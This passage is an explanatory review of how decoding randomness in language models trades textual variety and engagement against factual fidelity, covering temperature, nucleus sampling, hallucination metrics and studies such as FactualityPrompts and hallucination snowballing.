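# The trade-off between creativity and factual fidelity in language-model text

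## How sampling works and what creativity, engagement and fidelity mean

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to choose the next token. Most decoding procedures choose partly at random, and developers can adjust the amount of randomness, usually through a setting called temperature.

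A common claim about that setting is that choosing words more randomly makes a model's text more varied and engaging, but also more likely to contain invented facts. This combines three claims: randomness produces variety, variety produces engagement, and randomness produces unsupported detail. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. If readers don't care for the extra variety, for instance, more randomness makes the text less accurate without making it more engaging. The evidence comes from nine cases, starting with an early model's continuations of encyclopedia passages and ending with a benchmark of 79 models. Each case tests at least one of the three claims.

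### From probabilities to words

At each step the model produces a list of raw scores, one per token. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and temperature (T) enters the calculation there:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Using any other temperature is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and then rescaling.

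In a simplified example, only three tokens can follow "She kept a pet": "dog" with probability 0.70, "cat" with 0.20 and "owl" with 0.10. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives the new probabilities. At T = 2 the power is one half, so we take the square roots instead and divide each by their sum.

| Temperature | dog | cat | owl |
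|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the words, only how often the model picks the unlikely ones. It picks "owl" about once in 54 draws at the low temperature, once in ten at T = 1, and once in five at the high temperature.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities to pieces of a stick of length 1, and sampling to throwing a dart at the stick. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. Greedy decoding skips the throw and takes the largest piece, so it writes "dog" every time. This is also what people mean by temperature 0. The formula can't divide by zero, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that software offering the setting usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding instead.

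Beam search doesn't choose tokens at random either, but it looks further ahead than greedy decoding. It keeps several partial texts and ranks them by the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With room for two candidates, it drops "owl" and keeps "dog" (probability 0.70) and "cat" (0.20). Suppose the most likely word after "dog" has probability 0.25, because many continuations are plausible, while "named" follows "cat" with probability 0.90. The products are 0.175 for "dog" and 0.18 for "cat", so beam search ranks the "cat" sequence first. Greedy decoding would have missed it because it keeps only the most likely first word, "dog".

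The other two methods also choose a token at random, but from a shorter list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales. With k = 2, "dog" and "cat" remain, at 0.78 and 0.22. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.85 it also keeps "dog" and "cat", because "dog" alone has a probability of 0.70 and the two together reach 0.90. Top-k keeps two tokens at any temperature, while the number top-p keeps can change. At T = 0.5 "dog" alone passes 0.85, so top-p keeps one token, and at T = 2 it needs all three. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, developers almost always combine temperature with one of these cut-offs, because a high temperature makes unwanted tokens more probable.

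None of these procedures takes truth into account. A fixed temperature flattens the distribution by the same rule after "She kept a pet", where many continuations would do, as after "The capital of Australia is", where only one is correct. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes methods that instead pick a new temperature for each prompt, or even for each token. But *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that temperature is still usually chosen by ad hoc experimentation for each application.

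### Why sampling took over

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for the most probable text under a language model works badly for open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model (one trained only to predict text), continue the openings of web documents. They collected 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each decoding method and compared them with text written by people. Their measures included the share of passages that ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times, and perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under the model.

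| Text | Passages stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Greedy decoding got stuck repeating itself in nearly three passages out of four, partly because each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a further repetition a higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues also argued that the most probable text was the wrong target. People avoid stating the obvious, so human writing regularly uses less probable words and has much higher perplexity than greedy or beam-search text.

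Unrestricted sampling stopped the loops but made the text too random. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor named Chuperas Omwell. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together hold a substantial share of the probability. If poor candidates hold 1 percent of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has about a 13 percent chance of avoiding them all. Each poor token then becomes part of the context for the next one, which makes further errors more likely.

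Nucleus sampling was their remedy, and it scored best (0.97) on a measure that combines the model's probabilities with people's judgments of how typical a text seems. Top-k with a large k scored almost as well (0.94). For both methods, they had to mix back in some of the low-probability tokens they had discarded to get a usable score. None of their measures tested whether statements were true, and their own sample of nucleus-sampled text, about stranded whales, ends up confusing whales with birds. The study gives good reason to use some randomness in open-ended writing, but it doesn't show how much that randomness reduces factual accuracy, which later experiments examined.

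The ranking of methods also varies. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* cites a 2024 comparison in which each method's performance depended heavily on the task, the model's size and its alignment (the training that fits a model to what people want). Because alignment matters, older findings about models like GPT-2 don't automatically carry over to the instruction-tuned models most people now use, which are base models trained further to follow requests and satisfy raters.

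### Variety is cheaper than creativity

Diversity is how much a set of outputs for the same prompt differ from each other. Adding "She kept a pet owl" to a batch of sentences about dogs increases its diversity. Adding "She kept a pet of" would also increase it, even though that sentence is unfinished and useless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the definition most psychologists accept: a creative product is new and also valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, effective or appropriate to the task. The second condition excludes what Kant called "original nonsense". Some philosophers reject it, arguing that a method of torture can be creative without being good. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. This suits text well, because what counts as good text depends on what somebody asked for. "She kept a pet silence, and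 fed it after dinner" is new and might fit a short story, but it would be a mistake in a veterinary record. When the task is to inform, an invented fact isn't valuable in this sense, however new it is, so creativity and accuracy aren't opposites by definition.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how far novelty and creativity can differ. They asked 26 professional writers to closely read passages of fiction, some from the New Yorker and some by language models, and to judge individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense alone, made sense in context and struck the reader as original. The researchers then checked how rare each expression's word sequences were in the models' training data. The odds that an expression was judged creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in rarity. Yet about 91 percent of the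 judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions were "not creative". For example, GPT-5 described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", which was rare but didn't make sense in context. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" was judged creative, although its word sequences were quite ordinary.

Saakyan and colleagues also found that in passages by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer wording was less likely to make sense in context. In the human passages, rarity made no difference. Writers can apparently use unusual words and still make sense, and these models were worse at it. The study didn't vary temperature, so we can't tell how much of this comes from decoding and how much from the models.

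Diversity still matters when judging a creative tool. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, treats diversity as a requirement because a model that offers only one striking idea is a weak creative partner. *CreativityPrism* (2025) scores quality, novelty and diversity separately because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a model's answers can be varied but all conventional.

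### Engagement has to come from people

Engagement is how interesting or enjoyable people find a text. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate texts, asking them to choose between two texts, or tracking whether they keep using a product. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues used the first two methods. Paid online workers each chatted with a bot for six turns and then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 4, including one on engagement. The researchers tested 28 versions of the bot, each with more than 100 workers.

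Some versions of the bot added a bonus for rare words during decoding. When someone said they were studying law, the bot without the bonus replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a moderate bonus, it also asked how long they had been studying. With a large bonus, it replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and with an even larger one, it produced fragments of several languages. Engagement ratings were highest at a moderate setting and low at both extremes. At the moderate setting, workers found the bot more interesting but less fluent and less sensible.

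In direct comparisons with a version that had no bonus, however, workers picked the setting with the best engagement ratings as the more interesting bot 75.5 percent of the time, and a stronger setting 84.1 percent of the time. The bot people find most interesting, then, isn't always the one they most enjoy talking to. Workers' leading reasons for their choices included "more information" and that the bot described its life in more detail. The bot had no actual life, only a few assigned lines of personality, and nobody in the study checked the details it made up.

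This is limited support for the second link. The bots used beam search, so they varied in how rare their words were, not in how randomly the words were chosen. Cutting repetition also improved every quality the workers rated, and the most engaging version got its score by repeating itself less and asking more questions.

Scoring diversity by computer is faster and cheaper than running studies like this, but texts can score well when they differ in little more than wording. Two common scores are distinct-n, which divides the number of different word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of sequences, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text overlaps with the others. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In the first set, the dog sometimes stays at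 home. In all four sentences of the second, the couple walks the dog in the park, twice in the morning and twice in the evening, and little changes except the wording. Yet the second set scored higher, 0.593 to 0.486, on a version of Self-BLEU in which higher means more diverse. Zhang and colleagues also found that nonsense and randomly scrambled sentences get high diversity scores on measures of this sort.

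High temperature can also scramble text, so these scores are especially risky for testing the claim about randomness. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separated variety of form from variety of content. As answers to a question about what happened in the first 20 minutes, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ only in form, while "You won't believe what happened!" differs in content. Across three writing tasks, the distinct-n score had rank correlations with temperature of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. When people deliberately wrote sets of responses with high or low variety of content, the correlation between distinct-n and that variety was only 0.33 to 0.57, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for human ratings.

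Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, not its meaning. Their examples fit this conclusion. For a story about a neighbour's fire, four of the five endings at T = 0.25 were "It was a fire." At T = 1.1 the endings varied, but one read "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The conclusion may be a little strong, because it rests on which scores tracked temperature best, and human ratings of diversity also tracked it fairly well, at 0.69 to 0.81. People saw more variety at higher temperatures, but less than the word counts implied. Neither the counts nor the ratings measured whether they enjoyed it.

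### Faithful to a source, or true of the world

Fidelity also covers both faithfulness and factuality. Faithfulness means that the source the model was given supports the text's statements, and factuality means that those statements agree with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars" is faithful but false, while "The 2024 Olympics took place in Paris" is true but unfaithful.

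In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check the one-sentence summaries that four systems of the time produced for 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 73 to 79 percent of the summaries contained something the article didn't support. One article in the collection described Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A summary that says "2016" is factually correct, but the article doesn't support it.

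Of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, 77 percent also included information that wasn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues presumed these additions were true, since the journalists had background knowledge. When annotators checked the systems' additions, more than 90 percent turned out to be wrong. On a test of faithfulness to the article alone, the journalists would have scored about the same as the systems. Maynez and colleagues considered added background acceptable when it is true, and remarked that an engaging sports report needs some of it for color.

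It also matters whether a text contradicts its source or adds to it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying they rejected it contradicts the article. A summary saying that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine adds a claim that readers can neither confirm nor refute from the article. The third link in the claim is mainly about additions.

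Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means. Maynez and colleagues count anything the source doesn't support, even a correct "2016". Bang and colleagues define it as inconsistency with the prompt or the training data. By their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 isn't hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, although the answer is out of date. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that every test should state which reference counts as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A grader would mark that reply wrong in a test of summarization but right in a test of general knowledge. Hallucination rates from different papers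 may therefore not be comparable.

The narrower sense of hallucination, content presented as fact that neither the source nor the world supports, is more useful for discussing the trade-off. Under this definition, "2016" is unfaithful but not a hallucination, and a novelist's inventions don't count either. The claim about randomness most directly predicts unsupported elaboration, which is the addition of specific details such as names, numbers or scenes. For example, if a source says only that a fire damaged the town library, "The fire destroyed 4,000 books while the librarian, Clara Voss, watched from the street" is livelier, but three of its details are hallucinations if it is presented as news rather than fiction.

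## Encyclopedia passages continued by a base model

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, ran the clearest early test of the claim that randomness produces unsupported detail. They had base models continue sentences on topics that Wikipedia covers, then compared the continuations with the encyclopedia. Random sampling produced more unsupported names, dates and numbers than greedy decoding, which often produced repetitive text. Those models are several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but the effect of decoding is easy to see because the researchers ran the same models on the same prompts with both methods.

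### What the test counts

The test, FactualityPrompts, has 8,000 true prompts and 8,000 false ones, each about ten tokens long. Lee and colleagues took them from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators rewrote Wikipedia sentences, changing the facts in some. "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath" is a true prompt, and "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom" is a false one. The five models were trained on the same texts and ranged from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each continuation could be up to 150 tokens long.

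The researchers first discarded sentences that were unlikely to state a checkable fact: questions, sentences with "I" or "we", and sentences without a named entity. Named entities are mainly names of people, places and organizations, but the software that found them also counts dates and numbers. The first score is the named-entity error:

entity error = entities missing from the Wikipedia article / all entities in the continuation

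If a continuation about Barack Obama mentions Hawaii, 1961, Chicago and Toronto, and the article mentions all except Toronto, the entity error is 25 percent.

The second score, the entailment ratio, is the share of continuations that follow from Wikipedia. For each continuation, the researchers picked two sentences from the article, the one most similar in wording and the one most similar in meaning. A separate model then judged whether the continuation followed from them. The score is strict because a continuation that these sentences neither support nor contradict counts as a failure. Even the largest model never scored above 32 percent.

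Both scores rely on a single article, so a true detail that the article omits counts as an error. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. On statements from model-written biographies, an older method that consults one Wikipedia page matched human fact-checkers' judgments 70 percent of the time. The paper's method, which adds a web search, matched them 89 percent of the time.

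The entity score can also miss an invention. In one sampled continuation from the study by Lee and colleagues, Leonardo DiCaprio badly wanted the lead in *What's Eating Gilbert Grape* but gave it to Johnny Depp because there were too many lines to learn. The anecdote looks invented, but both men acted in the film, so their names would probably pass the test.

To test the scores, the researchers compared them with human judgments of 200 continuations. One of the paper's own authors checked all 200, and the scores correlated strongly with those judgments, at 0.81 for the entailment ratio and −0.77 for the entity error, which is negative because more errors mean less factual text. Two paid workers also checked the continuations, but the correlations with the majority vote of all three people were only 0.47 and −0.46. The researchers trusted the author's labels more because fact-checking is slow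 and the author had spent a long time on it. That's reasonable, but the strong correlation therefore depends on one person who knew what the scores were for. The scores are probably good enough to compare decoding methods over thousands of continuations, but not to judge a single one.

They measured diversity by having each model continue every prompt ten times and calculating a distinct-n score for four-word sequences. They said diversity makes text more interesting and engaging, but they didn't test this claim by asking readers.

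### Fewer errors, but more repetition

These are the results for the largest model, with 530 billion parameters:

| | True prompts, top-p 0.9 | True prompts, greedy | False prompts, top-p 0.9 | False prompts, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity error | 33.3% | 20.9% | 40.5% | 28.0% |
| Entailment ratio | 11.8% | 31.9% | 7.3% | 19.9% |
| Diversity | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Repetition | 0.1% | 15.9% | 0.1% | 16.3% |

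With true prompts, sampling raised the entity error from 20.9 to 33.3 percent. The gap was 12 to 15 percentage points for all five models. Larger models made fewer errors, but decoding could matter more than size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding had a lower entity error, at 28.1 percent, than the 530-billion-parameter model with sampling.

Some of greedy decoding's advantage comes from making fewer claims. When the prompt was "San Francisco is the location of a bridge", the greedy continuation kept repeating that the bridge was in San Francisco, which counts as accurate because the prompt is true. The sampled continuation called San Francisco an island and then described Chinatown. But restating the prompt can't explain the whole gap, because greedy decoding also had the higher entailment ratio with false prompts, 19.9 percent to 7.3 percent, and a restated false prompt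 shouldn't follow from Wikipedia.

Greedy decoding produces the same continuation every time, so a diversity score that pools ten copies can't rise much above 0.1, however varied the passage is. The score of 0.08 is therefore a poor guide to how a single passage reads. The repetition score is a better guide, and it shows the same problem that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2.

The lung cancer prompt shows both kinds of failure. With greedy decoding, the model gave an American Cancer Society estimate of new cases in the United States, then repeated the sentence until it reached the length limit. With sampling, it continued, "That would make an oxygen mask one of the more popular treatments", and added that the mask eases breathing and gives patients back their strength. This is fluent and follows naturally from the mention of breathlessness, but it is elaboration that nothing in the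 prompt supports. The entity score would probably not count it because it contains no name, place or date.

### How one draw becomes an invented passage

A single wrong token can make a factual sentence false. Lee and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama was born in 1961", which becomes false if the last token is "1962". Suppose a model gives 1961 a probability of 0.70, 1962 a probability of 0.15, 1960 a probability of 0.10 and 1964 a probability of 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks 1961. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 samples from the three most likely years, so it picks a wrong one about 26 percent of the time.

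Names, dates and numbers are especially risky because many candidates fit the grammar and the topic, but usually only one is true. Greedy decoding only helps when the model's most likely candidate is the right one. When it's wrong, greedy decoding gives the wrong answer every time, while sampling would sometimes give the right one. The largest model made errors like this with greedy decoding. It attributed Nicholas Sparks's novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, and wrongly said that the actor Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister.

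The model then generates later tokens that fit the one it has drawn. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, showed this by changing one word in the opening of an answer and letting ChatGPT finish it. When the answer began by advising people to keep tax records for "at least" seven years, ChatGPT wrote that this would prepare them for audits. When they changed "at least" to "at most", it wrote that seven years was enough to cover the usual time limit for audits. Both explanations sound reasonable, but the advice is very different.

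*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes how false text in the context makes related false output more likely through association. The false prompts in FactualityPrompts had this effect even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. After a sentence that described *Modern Family* as a Dutch sitcom, the model called it the first Dutch series produced in HD and added a production company, an earlier show by that company and a Dutch screenwriter. With random sampling, an unlucky draw can introduce the first false statement, and the model then adds details because it tends to stay consistent with earlier text.

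A passage with many names and dates gives the model many chances to go wrong. Suppose it contains ten such choices, and each one independently has a chance e of adding an unsupported detail. The chance of at least one is then:

1 − (1 − e)¹⁰

If e is 0.10, the chance of at least one unsupported detail is 65 percent. If e is 0.20, the chance is 89 percent, and the average number of unsupported details doubles from one to two. At the entity error rates that Lee and colleagues measured for their largest model on true prompts, the chance would be 90 percent with greedy decoding and 98 percent with sampling. By this estimate, greedy decoding reduces errors, but few passages of that length would be free of them.

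### When one error leads to another

The formula assumes that one error has no effect on the next. At the opposite extreme, all ten details are right or wrong together. With e = 0.10, only 10 percent of passages would then contain an error, instead of 65 percent, but all ten details in those passages would be wrong. The average number of errors per passage would be one in both cases. When errors cluster, therefore, more passages are fully accurate, but the inaccurate ones contain more errors.

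Earlier errors could also raise the overall error rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple formula, in which the chance of an error at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the chance of an error when all earlier steps are correct and c is how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. If q is 0.10 and c is 0.1, the chance grows to about 24 percent by the tenth step. The formula is meant only to give an intuition. It assumes that every step is equally hard, and the researchers didn't fit it to data.

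Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue against applying the independence formula to every token, which would predict that almost no long text is free of errors. They point out that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend heavily on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. After a mistake on one of the important tokens, the later text stays consistent with the mistake, so errors cluster. The argument is built from other researchers' findings, and nobody has measured all its error rates together. Still, it suggests that counting the names and dates in a passage makes more sense than counting its tokens.

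The best-known evidence that errors lead to more errors comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a US state had ever had a senator who had attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models usually answered "yes" or "no" first and explained afterwards. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 isn't prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

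GPT-4 got 83 percent of the questions wrong, and GPT-3.5 got 60 percent wrong. When Zhang and colleagues asked separately about the false claims each model had made to support its wrong answers, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own and GPT-3.5 rejected 67 percent. So the models often supported a wrong answer with a claim they could identify as false, which the researchers call snowballing.

All of these answers came from greedy decoding, so snowballing doesn't need randomness. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that higher temperatures barely changed the results. GPT-4's error rate was 83.4 percent at temperature 0, 82.5 at 0.6 and 81.7 at 0.9. Asking the models to think step by step had a much larger effect, because they then worked on the problem before committing to an answer. GPT-4's error rate fell to 3.9 percent and GPT-3.5's to 9.4 percent, although the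 open model Llama 2 didn't improve. The researchers chose questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step, so these rates are a poor guide to how often snowballing happens in ordinary use.

Zhao and colleagues found almost no sign that errors led to more errors in biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with greedy decoding. In one experiment they falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, and the accuracy of all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 percent. In unaltered biographies, a false statement made the next one slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no clear effect on statements after that.

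These findings are compatible if some first errors constrain the text that follows more than others do. Once a model has written that a prime number is not prime, it can only support that claim with false factors. A wrong date of birth places few limits on the rest of an actor's biography. An invented anecdote or a false premise, like the Dutch *Modern Family*, is probably closer to the prime number error, because the sentences that follow have to be about it.

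Zhao and colleagues found that longer biographies were less accurate, with the share of supported statements falling from 94.5 percent at about 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. They attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well, since accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. If so, the error rate rises in a long passage even when earlier errors don't cause later ones, and a model will invent more facts when it has to write more, at any temperature.

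Later text can also make an error harder to find. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, researchers planted 346 errors in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial analyses. GPT-4o detected 72.0 percent of them at the first stage. At the fourth stage, it detected 50.9 percent, after the agents had turned the false figures into calculations and then into prose.

### Less randomness toward the end of a sentence

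Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more damage late in a sentence than at its start. Almost any opening is acceptable, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. They proposed factual-nucleus sampling, a version of top-p sampling that lowers the cut-off with each token:

pₜ = max(ω, p · λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting cut-off, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. The cut-off returns to p at the start of each new sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, it falls like this:

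| Position in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

If each word is one token, the year in "Barack Obama was born in 1961" comes sixth, where the cut-off is 0.53. In the earlier example, 1961 had a probability of 0.70, which passes the cut-off by itself, so the model has to choose it. But the cut-off depends only on position. The last word of "She kept a pet dog" comes fifth, where the cut-off is 0.59. "Dog" also had a probability of 0.70, so the rule also removes "cat" and "owl", although both would have been fine.

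The researchers tested the method mainly on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. With true prompts, the results were:

| Decoding | Entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

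With a floor of 0.3, the method removed about four fifths of the extra entity errors that top-p sampling caused, but diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.55 and repetition increased. A floor of 0.7 kept most of the diversity and removed about half of the extra errors. The reset also matters, because without the reset or the floor, repetition was 30.7 percent, almost as high as with greedy decoding.

A lower fixed cut-off also reduces errors, so the researchers compared factual-nucleus sampling with top-p sampling at values from 0.3 to 0.9. At the same level of diversity, factual-nucleus sampling produced fewer entity errors. This suggests that errors depend on where in a sentence the randomness occurs, as well as how much there is.

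Training had an even larger effect. Lee and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia, with two changes. They put the article's title before every sentence, so that a sentence beginning with "He" kept its link to the right person, and trained the models only on the second half of each sentence. With the same top-p sampling, the small model's entity error fell from 52.4 to 31.6 percent, while its diversity fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. Training on Wikipedia without these changes hardly helped.

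After the extra training, the largest model's entity error with top-p sampling fell from 33.3 to 18.3 percent. That was lower than the 20.9 percent it had reached with greedy decoding before the training, and the text was far less repetitive. So the number of errors that a given amount of randomness produces depends on how much probability the model puts on false details. The trade-off remained, though. Diversity fell from 0.90 to 0.68, and combining the training with factual-nucleus sampling lowered the entity error to 14.5 percent but also lowered diversity to 0.33.

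### Telling ignorance from freedom

A better rule would reduce randomness only where the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. This is difficult because the probabilities can look the same where many words are acceptable. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that hasn't learned who wrote a film and spreads its probability over many names. The model also spreads its probability over many words at the start of a new sentence, where most of them would be fine.

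Their solution uses models of different sizes from the same family. Larger models tend to be more certain of the screenwriter's name, but they remain uncertain about how the next sentence will begin, because there's no single right answer. The researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. They trained a very small model to predict how entropy falls as models grow, and extended that curve to estimate the entropy of an infinitely large model. The difference between the actual model's predicted entropy and this estimate, d, represents uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. The cut-off for top-p sampling is then:

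cut-off = exp(−d / T)

In this formula, T is a setting separate from the sampling temperature. If T is 2 and d is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.95, so the model can choose from many tokens. The cut-off falls to 0.61 if d rises to 1.

Chang and colleagues tested REAL sampling on FactualityPrompts with Pythia, an open base model with 6.9 billion parameters. It was more factual than top-p sampling at the same level of diversity, and it also improved results with OPT, a model from another family. The difference was smaller when paid workers compared continuations of 100 prompts by REAL sampling and by top-p sampling with p = 0.6. They rated REAL sampling higher overall in 29.5 percent of comparisons and lower in 17 percent, with the rest tied. For factuality the figures were 26 and 20.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage in factuality was clearer, at 35.5 to 21.5 percent,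 when the researchers combined REAL sampling with contrastive decoding, a method that favors tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does.

Some of the measured diversity in these experiments comes from hallucination. If ten continuations name ten different screenwriters, the diversity score goes up, although most of the names are wrong. A method that removes the invented names will lower the score even if it removes nothing a reader would want. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from how researchers measure diversity.

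One way around this is to count only the correct outputs. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, did so with a small model they had trained to find routes through an artificial network. They asked for a route between the same two points 3,000 times at each of several temperatures from 0 to 3. As the temperature rose, the model produced more distinct routes, but a smaller share of them were valid. It found the most distinct valid routes at an intermediate temperature. A network of points is much simpler than an encyclopedia, so this result can't be used to predict the best temperature for encyclopedia text.

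Li and colleagues tried a simpler rule, greedy-nucleus sampling. It uses greedy decoding when the model's entropy is low and top-p sampling when it's high. This allows randomness exactly where the model is unsure, including in the screenwriter example, where REAL sampling would restrict it. They tested the rule on Llama 2-Chat, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, with about 200 questions in each of five subjects. GPT-4 checked the statements in each answer. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucination:

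| Subject | Greedy | Top-p | Greedy-nucleus | Factual-nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 69.1% | 79.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Finance | 69.4% | 63.4% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
| Science | 49.3% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 41.0% |
| Education | 71.5% | 61.5% | 73.3% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge | 77.4% | 74.9% | 83.1% | 76.7% |

Greedy-nucleus sampling did worst in finance, education and general knowledge. Factual-nucleus sampling did best in science but worse than ordinary top-p sampling in three of the other subjects. With so few questions per subject, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that balancing diversity and factuality reduces hallucination, but their results support this only for some subjects. They also note that both methods are sensitive to their settings.

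More surprisingly, greedy decoding led to more hallucinations than top-p sampling in finance, education and general knowledge, the reverse of the result for base models. For ChatGPT, the two methods differed by less than three points in four of the five subjects, an early sign that randomness has little effect on the accuracy of newer instruction-tuned models.

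## Chatbots that talk from a source text

Some chatbots have to base their replies on a source, such as a passage or a database of facts. The replies should be faithful to that source, but people should also enjoy the conversation. These chatbots are a better test of the trade-off than encyclopedia continuations, because researchers can check a reply against its source and also ask people whether it interests them.

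### Does knowledge make a chatbot better company?

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset that several later studies used. It contains conversations between pairs of paid workers on 1,365 topics, from Gouda cheese to bowling. One worker, the "wizard", could see passages from Wikipedia. The other, the "apprentice", couldn't see them and played a curious learner. Before each reply, the wizard picked a relevant sentence or marked that none was used. Wizards were told to present the sentence in a fun and engaging way rather than parrot it. In one conversation about ice cream, the wizard found a sentence about adding bacon to egg custard and asked whether the apprentice had heard of bacon ice cream.

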